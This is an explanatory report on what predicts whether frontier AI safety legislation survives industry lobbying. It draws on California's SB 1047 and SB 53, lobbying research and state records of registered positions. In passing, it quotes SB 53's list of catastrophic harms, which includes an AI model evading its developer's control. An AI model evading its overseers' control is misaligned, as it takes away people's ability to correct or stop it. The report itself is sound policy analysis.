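# What predicts whether frontier AI safety legislation survives organized industry opposition

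## What counts as a frontier AI safety bill surviving opposition?

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down, and would have exposed developers to state lawsuits over the worst harms. Exactly a year later, he signed Senate Bill 53, which covered the same subject. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and some of the same industry groups opposed both. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. If SB 53 got through because Wiener left out what the industry most disliked, it isn't clear that the opposition lost.

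New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and other bills are pending. Asking what predicts their survival requires some definitions first.

### The duties in such a bill

A frontier AI safety bill puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to reduce severe or catastrophic harm. Laws on deepfakes, hiring software or data privacy do not count, because they concern other harms and usually other companies. For example, the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

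These bills draw on a fairly stable menu of duties:

- A threshold settles which developers the bill covers. SB 53 reaches anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heavier duties on those with over $500 million in revenue the year before.
- A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework, publishes it and must then follow it.
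- Incident reports go to a state office. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois allows 72 hours in ordinary cases, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.
- Testing before release can mean two quite different things. SB 1047 would have required risk assessments and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 only makes large developers publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks.
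- Outside audits bring in a third party to check compliance. Illinois requires one every year.
- Liability makes a developer answer for the harm its model causes, and not only for missing paperwork. SB 53 has none. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener's own summary on social media: "No liability."
- Penalties vary a lot. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offense, and 30% for a repeat. For a model at that bill's $100 million cost threshold, 10% comes to $10 million.
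- Whistleblower protection stops a developer from punishing employees who report dangers to the authorities.

Some of these duties require a developer to describe what it does, while others restrict what it may do or make failure expensive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with international and industry frameworks and finds that all of them include a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

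### Who fights these bills, and why

Organized opposition means companies, trade associations and other groups working in a coordinated or parallel way to stop or weaken a bill. Opponents of SB 1047 included venture capitalists, startup leaders and OpenAI, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators, lists eight opponents of that bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. It also lists nearly fifty supporters, including AI safety groups, labor unions, children's advocates, the state Democratic Party and the University of California.

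Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on either list, though both took part in the debate. OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed up to European rules or a federal safety agreement, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. Both companies backed the Illinois bill in 2026. The industry is therefore not always on one side, and a definition of opposition that counted only registered names would miss some of the largest companies.

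In a letter reprinted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued that "catastrophic risk" was too vague, so a company might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than for anything the company had done. The association also objected to heavy planning for speculative scenarios, the burden on startups, and the publication of details that rivals or attackers could exploit. Transformer reported that other opponents warned of a patchwork of conflicting state rules. TechNet told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards existed. Shutdown and liability duties would fall hardest on developers of open models, because they publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to copy and alter, and cannot switch those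 copies off or supervise their use.

The strength of these objections depends on the bill's text. The objection about harm to startups is weak against the final SB 53, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The Chamber of Progress was criticizing an earlier draft. Vagueness matters more where a developer can be penalized for misjudging a risk than where it must publish a document. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is harder to dismiss, since even the closely related California and Illinois laws set different reporting deadlines.

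Newsom raised nearly the opposite objection in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

Supporters start from the developers' own warnings that their systems could become very dangerous. The companies have promised to manage the danger, but without a law nobody can hold them to the promise. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also points to Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. No authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have chosen differently. One of SB 1047's sponsors argued in a statement from Senator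 Scott Wiener's office that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly", so waiting for proof is risky. Disclosure laws partly get around the disagreement about evidence by producing more of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 this way, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point. That agreement doesn't extend to liability or bans on release.

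### From introduction to effective date

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a bill, and state legislatures have many. The table follows SB 53, with dates and votes from the Senate briefing and two bill trackers, Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | What happened to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Nobody | January 7, 2025 |
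| Policy committees | The chair, by refusing a hearing; the members, by voting no | Passed 13–0 in two Senate committees |
| Fiscal committee | The chair or members, often citing cost to the state | Passed 6–0 |
| Floor of the first chamber | Leaders who schedule votes; a majority | Passed the Senate 37–0 |
| Second chamber | The same people at each of the same steps | Passed the Assembly on September 12 |
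| Return to the first chamber | A majority that rejects the changes | Senate agreed 29–8 |
| Governor | The governor, by veto | Signed September 29 |
| Effective date | Courts, Congress or a later legislature | January 1, 2026 |

Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one stage, so its supporters have to win at all of them. If a bill faces eight veto points and has an independent 90% chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The true figure would be higher because real stages are not independent (a bill that pleases one committee will tend to please the next). Opponents still need only one win, however, and this is one source of the status quo advantage, the tendency of existing policy to persist.

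The fiscal committee is easy to overlook, but opponents can use it to fight a safety bill on budget grounds, even when the bill would cost the state very little. California's Department of Justice, for example, expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year.

Early votes are weak evidence that a bill will survive. The Senate voted 37–0 before the Assembly added duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, and eight senators voted no once those duties were in the text. SB 1047 also moved through the legislature with little resistance. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Lovely described how the industry focused on the governor instead. That was sensible because California's legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

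Congress has similar stages, but most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports. Congress can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A company may therefore fight a state bill while asking for a federal one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. People could support such a bill because they want the new duties or mainly because they want the state laws gone.

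### Three tests of survival

This report uses three separate tests of survival: the bill is enacted, its core duties remain in the text, and the law takes effect and stays in force.

A bill can survive by one measure and fail by another. In a hypothetical case, a state senator introduces a bill that requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, submit to a yearly outside audit and pay damages if a model causes a catastrophe. Trade associations object, a committee in the second chamber removes the audit and the damages, and the governor signs what is left. The bill has been enacted, but without the duties that would have checked a developer's conduct or made bad conduct costly. If the law takes effect in January and Congress preempts it in June, it has also failed to stay in force. If the governor had instead vetoed the original bill, its text would have stayed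 intact but it would not have become law.

Which duties count as core is partly a matter of judgment. It is probably fairest to choose them from the bill as introduced, before anyone knows the result, so that supporters can't later define the core as whatever remained.

Staying in force needs a separate check because parts of a signed law may not yet be operating. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit duty begins a year after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As of December 2026, the audit duty is intact but does not yet bind anyone. SB 53 has been in effect since January, but its section on a public computing cluster operates only if the legislature funds it. Ziosi says California's early choices about which companies to cover, and how detailed their frameworks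 must be, will shape the law for years.

### How opponents can lose the vote and still win

Dilution, the goal of many opponents, is the removal or weakening of a bill's duties on its way to enactment. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the state Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups as "opposed unless amended", which amounts to an offer to negotiate. The committee added a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, but the Assembly later dropped it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Chamber was still listed as an opponent in September, so the bill's enactment would count as a defeat for it in a simple tally of positions and outcomes, even though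 the bill had been weakened.

Even a careful comparison of a bill's drafts can miss a larger concession made before the bill was introduced. SB 53 never contained SB 1047's liability provisions, so their loss appears only when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047. Opponents also gain from delay, as when the veto of SB 1047 gave developers another year without frontier safety duties. A weakened law can then become the model for others. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward SB 53's narrower text once California had settled on it.

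Bills can also lose provisions for reasons other than lobbying. Sponsors sometimes amend them to fix bad drafting or save money. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report that, as Transformer observed, contained no serious discussion of legal liability, and its influence on SB 53 is hard to separate from the industry's. A provision dropped in one state can also pass later in another. Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement less than a year after California dropped its own. TechNet objected, while the two best-known developers were in support.

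## How often does the status quo win when organized interests fight over policy?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 federal issues for four years and found that existing policy did not change on 58 of them. It is probably the best available evidence on how often lobbying campaigns in Washington succeed, mainly because of how the issues were chosen.

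Many earlier studies had looked only at bills that reached a floor vote, but most proposals die before then. Of the 98 issues, 35 never had a congressional hearing, and only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber. A study limited to floor votes would have missed nearly half the sample, and presumably a large share of the failures.

US law requires organizations that lobby the federal government to file regular reports on the areas they lobby in. The researchers drew organizations at random from these reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist on each organization's staff about the last federal issue that person had worked on, even if the work was only a phone call. The issues ranged from permanent trade relations with China to limits on the sale of bear organs. Corporations, trade associations and professional groups supplied about three-quarters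 of them, so the sample reflects what lobbyists spend their time on rather than what the public worries about. It also leaves out ideas so hopeless that nobody was lobbying for them, so the failure rate for all proposals is probably higher than in the sample.

The interviews ran from 1999 to 2002, covering the end of the Clinton administration and the start of George W. Bush's. Each lobbyist named allies and opponents, and the researchers interviewed some of them too. Through 315 interviews and a search of public documents, they identified 2,221 advocates, about four in ten of them government officials who were themselves pushing for an outcome. They sorted the advocates into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, challengers who wanted to change policy and defenders who wanted to keep it.

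The researchers checked each issue at the end of the two-year Congress in which they first heard about it, and again at the end of the next Congress. They called a change significant if it had a large effect on the people the policy covered, and modest if it gave the challengers only a small part of what they wanted.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
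| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Existing policy survived on about seven issues in ten after two years and six in ten after four. When policy changed, the change was usually large. This doesn't show that challengers do better by asking for more, because people may ask for small changes mostly on minor issues that Congress ignores anyway. The results do suggest that patience helps challengers. Lobbying on 62 of the issues had started before the first two-year period and continued after it.

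These are rates for issues, and the rate for a single bill is much lower. Members of Congress introduced an average of nine bills on each issue, or roughly 880 in all, and policy changed on 40 issues. That is about one change for every 22 bills, close to the rate for Congress as a whole, which passes about 400 of the 8,000 or so bills introduced in a typical two-year term. The comparison is rough, since some of the 40 changes came from agencies and a few big issues attracted many bills. The distinction matters for AI legislation because California's SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed, but together they count as one issue, on which policy changed within two years.

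### How much money and organization helped

Baumgartner and colleagues measured how often the side with more resources got what it wanted, which is the simplest test of whether resources decide these fights. They did this for eight kinds of resource, using only issues on which at least one side had some of that resource.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
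| Mid-level government allies, such as committee chairs | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Finances of associations | 55% | 64 |
| Number of members | 53% | 64 |
| Spending on lobbying | 52% | 64 |
| Finances of businesses | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level government allies, such as the White House | 45% | 31 |

None of these is statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. The last figure is doubtful, however. It comes from the manuscript that the researchers submitted in July 2008, whereas *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2014) cites the published book for 78% for the side with more high-level officials and 50% for the side with more campaign contributions. The 78% is probably more accurate, since it comes from the later version and fits the other results on the president's role. The two versions hardly differ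 on campaign contributions.

A roughly 50-50 result could still mask an effect of resources, because it doesn't account for which side was defending existing policy. The researchers therefore built an index from ten measures, including lobbyists, lobbying budgets, contributions and members, and subtracted the opponents' score from each side's own. They added this difference to a statistical model along with government allies, types of opposition and other obstacles, and ran the model separately for the 63 sides defending existing policy and the 107 challenging it. The model estimates a side's chance of success within two years when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. "Low" and "high" resources mean the 20th and 80th percentiles.

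| Side | What changes | Chance of success before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Relative resources go from low to high | 76% | 94% |
| Challengers | Relative resources go from low to high | 17% | 32% |
| Defenders | The administration pushes for change | 88% | 29% |
| Challengers | The administration defends existing policy | 24% | 6% |

Resources helped both sides. Well-resourced defenders of the status quo lost 6% of the time, compared with 24% for defenders with low resources, and well-resourced challengers were nearly twice as likely to win as challengers with low resources. But defending the status quo made far more difference than having resources. Defenders with low resources succeeded about three-quarters of the time, compared with about a third for challengers with high resources.

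The estimated advantage of having more resources also shrank over four years, by about half for defenders of the status quo and to almost nothing for challengers. If that pattern is real, a well-funded defense mostly delays policy change, though delay can still be very valuable to a company in a fast-moving industry.

In the same models, interest group opposition to a change made no detectable difference to the challengers' chance of success. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that opposition is harmless, since opposition might cut the odds of success by almost two-thirds or more than triple them. Groups also choose which proposals to fight. On 25 of the 98 issues, nobody defended existing policy, usually because the proposal was making no progress and fighting it would have wasted effort. Because proposals that attract opponents tend to be the ones with a real chance, comparing opposed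 and unopposed proposals makes opposition look weaker than it is.

On only 19 issues, one side had far more resources than the other, by at least one standard deviation on the index. Defenders had the advantage on seven of these and kept existing policy on six, while challengers had it on 12 and got a change on five. Baumgartner and colleagues take this as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win when the imbalance is large. That seems right for defenders, though seven cases are very few. It is hard to accept for challengers, because their 42% success rate is almost exactly the rate of change in the whole sample.

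One reason for the weak link between money and outcomes is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, and everyone on a side gets the same result. A group's resources were only weakly correlated with those of its allies (.05 to .31, where 1 would mean that the rich allied only with the rich). For example, large telecommunications companies joined consumer groups and organizations representing Mexican Americans in a campaign against a federal tax on phone bills, and the companies paid for everything.

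Businesses also spent much of their time fighting each other. On the 11 issues where business and labor unions were on opposite sides, business won nine. On 16 others, business stood alone against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, and it won nine and lost seven. The second result looks encouraging for a coalition like the one behind SB 53, which included unions and advocacy groups, but the numbers are small and a broad coalition may form because a proposal already looks winnable.

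The models were better at predicting which defenders would win than which challengers would. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing from the average and 1 is perfect, the model for defenders scored 0.29 after two years and the model for challengers scored 0.11. After four years, the score for challengers was 0.04. Baumgartner and colleagues say in the book's synopsis that resources account for less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Other studies of money and business influence use different designs and don't all agree.

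### The administration's position

The administration's stance mattered more than any other factor in the models. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration actively opposed existing policy, and on one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Opposition from members of Congress had no comparable effect.

Presidents can also change policy without signing or vetoing a bill. One of the 98 issues was a proposal to let manufacturers produce generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying a fee to the companies that had developed them. Those companies opposed it and had more resources than its supporters. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

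*Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (McKay and Webb, 2018) reports a similar result from older interviews. The amount of lobbying had no significant effect on whether a proposal was adopted, after accounting for the president's position. McKay and Webb used other researchers' interviews with 776 Washington lobbyists, held in 1983 and 1984, about 77 proposals on agriculture, energy, health and labor. For each proposal, they added whether the president had publicly supported or opposed it, how prominent it was, how much attention Congress gave it, and whether Congress or an agency had adopted it. They also found that more lobbyists worked on an issue when the president took a position on it.

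I would be natural to read this as proof that presidents decide and lobbyists don't matter, but the evidence doesn't go that far.

A sample of only 77 proposals could easily miss a moderate effect of lobbying. McKay and Webb also cite several studies in which a president's support did little on its own to help a proposal become law. Mahoney and Baumgartner found, using the data on the 98 issues, that government officials tend to take a leading role on sides that already have strong resources and prominent officials behind them. Some of the administration's apparent power may therefore come from joining campaigns that would have won anyway.

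### Why existing policy is hard to move

People who want to change a policy first have to get attention for their proposal, and Baumgartner and colleagues found many proposals that failed because too few people cared about them. In 1997, for example, Congress changed how Medicare, the federal health program for older people, pays for care in nursing homes. A staff member copied into the bill an old list of professions that left out clinical social workers, who then lost their separate payments. Nobody organized against correcting the mistake. But the correction was tedious to explain, the budget office would count it as a new cost, and Congress had more urgent things to do, so the mistake wasn't corrected.

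A proposal that gets attention still has to pass every veto point, and each one takes time as well as votes. The campaign to repeal the phone tax had nearly 100 groups behind it and no organized opposition. In May 2000 the House passed the repeal with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities and put it off. In October its supporters attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the repeal died in committee. The House also voted 276–136 to let doctors bargain collectively with insurers, but no senator would sponsor a matching bill.

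Defenders of existing policy also have the easier argument. They only need to show that the replacement might cost more than its supporters say, fail, or have unforeseen side effects, and they can do this without showing that the existing policy is good. An untried proposal is always open to such doubts, and people tend to give more weight to possible losses than to possible gains. Most issues also have specialists who have worked on them for years and will quickly point out whatever a new argument leaves out.

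The advantage of the status quo also works against industry when industry wants the change. Dell, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies lobbied to loosen limits on exports of powerful computers. They argued that foreign competitors sold similar machines and that the rules couldn't keep up with the technology. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee didn't want to look soft on defense, and the lobbying failed.

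Opponents mobilize when a proposal starts to look likely to pass. They can wait until then because most threats disappear without any effort from them. The resources of the two sides therefore tend to rise together, with a correlation of .44 on issues where policy stayed the same and .40 where it changed. This is probably the main reason having more money so rarely decided the outcome.

The same process can also produce change. Officials and lobbyists watch each other for signs of what is likely to pass, and once enough of them expect a change, others join in. Some opponents then decide that they can't stop the proposal and try to dilute it instead. Baumgartner and colleagues use this process to explain why policy tends to stay put for years and then change a lot at once. It also suggests that dilution should be most common once opponents believe that some kind of law is coming.

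### What European studies add

*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but could protect its interests when there was little conflict between groups or when the European Parliament had a restricted role. The data cover 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, with 112 disputed issues and 1,043 advocates (LSE, *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, 2015).

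Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured success. They measured how far the outcome moved from existing policy toward an advocate's ideal, so an advocate who wants no change can never score above zero. Suppose that 0 stands for existing policy, with no new rules, and 100 for the strictest rules anyone wants. A trade association wants 0, a consumer group wants 100, and the final law comes out at 30. The law is 30 points closer to the consumer group's ideal than existing policy was, and 30 points further from the association's. This counts as a loss for the association even if the Commission first proposed 80 and the association got that down to 30.

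The European sample also starts later in the process. Every case was a formal proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive, which has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. These proposals were already on the agenda and had the executive's support. In the American models, the chance that defenders of the status quo would succeed fell to 29% when the administration was pushing for change, so the two bodies of research are more compatible than they look.

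European business sometimes succeeds in defending the status quo. In *Keeping the status quo*, Gross studied a failed proposal for an EU-wide form of class action, which business firmly opposed and citizen groups supported. Gross called the result puzzling because some earlier research had found that European business usually fails to defend existing policy, especially on consumer and environmental protection. The lack of media attention partly explained the result. Frontier AI bills have had a good deal of press coverage, so their opponents may be less able to benefit from low media attention.

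### How far this applies to state AI bills

All 98 issues were federal, so the percentages don't directly apply to state legislatures. Some of the obstacles are probably smaller there. In Congress, many proposals failed because their supporters couldn't build a bipartisan coalition. Democrats held the legislature and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws, so the bills didn't depend on Republican votes. Both of Wiener's bills also had a committed sponsor and hearings, which many of the federal proposals lacked. But in a state that one party controls, a few leaders can stop a bill, and opponents know whom to lobby. State records of who supported and opposed each bill are a better guide to the size of the status quo's advantage there.

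The outcome is harder to predict in a field with little existing regulation. Each of the 98 issues concerned a policy already in place, which is central to how Baumgartner and colleagues explain the weak effect of money. They argue that existing policy already reflects the power of wealthy groups, because those groups won earlier policy fights, so there is no particular reason for the next change to favor them again. Frontier AI developers had been through few such fights when SB 1047 appeared, and the absence of safety duties was partly a result of the technology being new. The explanation therefore may not fully apply, and money could matter more in AI than it did in the sample.

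A new field also lacks some of the things that hold old policies in place, such as an agency with settled routines or officials who wrote the current rules, which should help challengers. But opponents can raise doubts more effectively when nobody has experience with the kind of law under discussion. The closest case in the sample is the sale of prescription drugs over the internet, then a new business. It had seven sides, more than any other issue, and Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the newness of the field may have been one reason. Members introduced bills in three successive Congresses, and none passed. One case can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that an unregulated field is easy to regulate.

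Once a law takes effect, the status quo advantage also shifts to its supporters. Companies that want to repeal SB 53 now face the same crowded agendas and veto points that its supporters did.

The findings about presidents apply only in part to governors. The models measured whether an administration actively campaigned on an issue, using its agencies and executive orders as well as its veto. A governor who stays silent until a bill arrives and then signs it does much less, so supporters can't expect the same boost. The power to block probably carries over better. Challengers had only a 6% chance of success when a president defended existing policy, even though Congress sometimes overrides vetoes, which California's legislature has not done in recent decades. A governor can also threaten a veto to get duties removed from a bill before signing it.

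## What does counting registered positions reveal?

Baumgartner and colleagues had to interview lobbyists to learn which side each organization was on, because federal lobbying reports show what an organization lobbied about but not what it wanted. Some states also require registered positions, which are public records that a named organization supports, opposes, wants to amend or is monitoring a bill. Researchers can use them to study every bill in a legislature, including those that never came to a vote.

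Counting the registered positions on each side is a poor way to predict whether a bill will pass, though the records are useful in other ways.

### Where the records come from

Some states require lobbyists or their clients to register their positions on bills. *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills*, by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government in New York, compares the rules. Colorado requires clients to report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill. Montana's categories are support, opposition and modification, while Nebraska's are only support and opposition. Wisconsin also has lobbyists upload supporting documents, such as memos.

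Other states have no such rule, but their committees keep records of who testified. In Illinois, people and organizations submit witness slips, short forms that tell a committee their position. In California, committee staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in the analysis they write for members. Getting onto such a list takes little effort. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) is a transcript of a September 2025 hearing on SB 53, where the chair allowed two witnesses per side and two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position.

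*CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) combines registry and testimony records from 17 states into a database of nearly 13 million positions. The table shows the states most relevant to AI bills and to research on lobbying. "Neutral" includes positions that are neither clear support nor clear opposition.

| State and type of record | Neutral positions | Average positions per bill |
|---|---|---|
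| Colorado, registry | 57.5% | 132.7 |
| Colorado, testimony | 7.3% | 22.6 |
| Montana, registry | 32.8% | 10.0 |
| Montana, testimony | 9.3% | 22.3 |
| Nebraska, registry | 26.3% | 23.5 |
| Wisconsin, registry | 26.3% | 6.6 |
| Illinois, testimony | 0.6% | 166.0 |

Neutral positions are common in registries but rare in testimony, even within the same state. Hall and colleagues suggest that groups prefer to negotiate over a bill's wording in private. They also point out that a group can hide its real position by lobbying on a bill while registering as neutral. Some groups registered as neutral may therefore oppose the bill.

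The Illinois average is high partly because individuals can file slips as well as organizations. One bill there attracted nearly 90,000 positions across several versions. A total like that mostly measures how many people each side could mobilize, so it isn't comparable with a count of organizations in Wisconsin.

New York's records are much thinner because lobbyists must report the numbers of the bills they work on but not whether they support or oppose them, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). Hearings don't provide this information either. The legislature held no public hearings on any of the 759 bills it passed in its 2026 session, according to Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026). Anyone who wants to know who opposed New York's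 frontier AI law has to piece it together from press reports and published letters.

A 2026 bill, S9557 in the Senate and A9559 in the Assembly, would have closed this gap by requiring lobbyists to report whether they supported or opposed a measure and whether they were proposing amendments. Opponents of the idea argued that positions are too complicated to report this way and that the state couldn't enforce the rule. In its *Memo of Support* (2026), Reinvent Albany replied that other states already do it.

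The New York State Senate (2026) passed the bill 58–0 on May 29, but the Assembly never passed it. The bill tracker page *Expands disclosure requirements for lobbyists* (FastDemocracy, 2026) lists a May 19 referral to the Rules Committee as the Assembly version's last step. New Yorkers can look up who lobbied on the bill, but not who opposed it.

### Opposition works mostly by keeping bills off the agenda

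Using registered positions from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, Butler and Miller (2022) found in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that lobbying predicts what happens to bills, especially when the lobbying is against a bill.

Butler and Miller then tested two explanations. Lobbyists might win over members of the committee handling a bill, in which case bills with more opposition should get more no votes there. Or lobbyists might influence whether a bill advances to a vote at all, which is called agenda control. Butler and Miller found no sign that lobbying won committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

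This makes sense because a chair or party leader can leave a bill off the calendar without a roll call that voters could look up. To defeat a bill in a committee vote, opponents must persuade a majority of members to oppose it publicly, which is harder, particularly if the bill is popular.

Agenda control is another reason why early votes are weak evidence that a bill will survive. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported in April 2024 that SB 1047 had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee despite the Chamber's opposition. The full Senate later passed the bill 32–1. By August, according to CalChamber, it was on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. The committee decides in one sitting which bills on the list may go to the floor. Many never do, though SB 1047 did.

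In Butler and Miller's results, lobbying could predict failure without causing it, because opponents may choose to fight bills that were already weak. The results also may not apply to the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws, because none of them was in the sample and the rules that create agenda control differ between states. Nebraska, for example, gives every bill a public hearing, so opponents there have to stop a bill at a later stage.

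Other studies suggest that lobbying has only a limited effect on what governments do. Butler and Miller cite one of these, Lewis's *Advocacy and Influence* (2013), which examines lobbying in Wisconsin. Wisconsin is also one of the three states Butler and Miller studied, so differences between states can't fully explain the disagreement. It probably has more to do with how each study measures lobbying and what it counts as an effect.

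McKay's *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) estimated that in Washington it takes about three and a half lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it. The estimate comes from the same 1980s interviews as McKay and Webb's study, whose null result for the amount of lobbying is a reason not to treat the ratio as a constant. Butler and Miller's result, from different legislatures and a later period, also indicates that opponents have an advantage.

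*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2020) used groups' public positions on bills in Congress to study which bills committees took up. Committees were more likely to act on a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign contributions predicted committee action much less well. One likely reason is that chairs want to spend their limited time on bills that can pass, and support from groups that rarely agree suggests that a bill can. If so, ten technology companies would add less to a bill's chances than one company, one union and one children's charity. But a bill that already has good prospects also attracts varied supporters more easily, which probably explains some of the relationship.

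### Why opposed bills can pass more often

Comparing the pass rates of bills with and without registered opponents can wrongly suggest that opposition helps bills pass, because groups mostly ignore bills that have little chance of passing. This problem is known as a selection effect.

Suppose legislators introduce 1,000 bills, of which 800 have no chance of passing and 200 are viable. Opponents register against 5% of the hopeless bills and 60% of the viable ones. A viable bill passes 40% of the time if it has registered opponents and 70% of the time if it doesn't.

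| | Opposed | Opposed and passed | Unopposed | Unopposed and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 bills with no prospects | 40 | 0 | 760 | 0 |
| 200 live bills | 120 | 48 | 80 | 56 |
| All 1,000 bills | 160 | 48 (30%) | 840 | 56 (7%) |

Opposition cuts a live bill's chance of passing from 70% to 40%. The bottom row alone would wrongly suggest that opposition helps bills pass, or at least does them no harm, because opposed bills pass 30% of the time overall and unopposed bills about 7%. Opposed bills have the higher overall rate because three-quarters of them are live, compared with fewer than one in ten unopposed bills.

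Limiting the comparison to bills that reached a vote presumably removes those with no prospects, but it also tends to understate the power of opponents who use agenda control to prevent votes. Suppose that 70 of the 80 unopposed live bills reach a vote and 56 pass, while only 60 of the 120 opposed live bills reach a vote and 48 pass. The pass rate among bills that got a vote is 80% for both groups, so opposition appears to have no effect, even though it kept many of the live bills it targeted from reaching a vote.

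The numbers are invented, but they suggest how to read a list of opponents. Serious opposition to an obscure bill is good evidence that someone thinks it could pass. Opposition to a frontier AI bill in a large state is hardly evidence of anything, because industry groups now follow all such bills closely. The relevant figure for those bills is the chance of passing among live bills with opponents, which is 40% in the example. That figure can't be found by comparing opposed and unopposed bills.

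The same problem affects the best-known record of opposition in California, the state Chamber of Commerce's annual list of the bills it most wants to stop, which it long called its "job killer" list. Only a few of these bills become law in a typical year. The Chamber's power probably explains some of this, but bills that would impose large costs on employers may also worry fiscal committees and governors regardless of the Chamber's position. A fair test would compare the listed bills with equally costly bills that the Chamber ignored, and there may be few of those.

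The list can also understate what the Chamber achieves. The Chamber can take a bill off the list after its sponsor agrees to amendments, and if the weakened bill becomes law, it counts as neither a defeat nor a success. A tally of how many listed bills the governor signed therefore misses this kind of weakening, which has been much of the fight over frontier AI bills.

### Positions on the AI bills

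Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, has the most informative record. It mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier AI safety. But it faced many of the same trade associations as frontier AI safety bills, and the state's registry shows when each organization changed its position. The table counts each organization once, by its last registered position, using the registry entries in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
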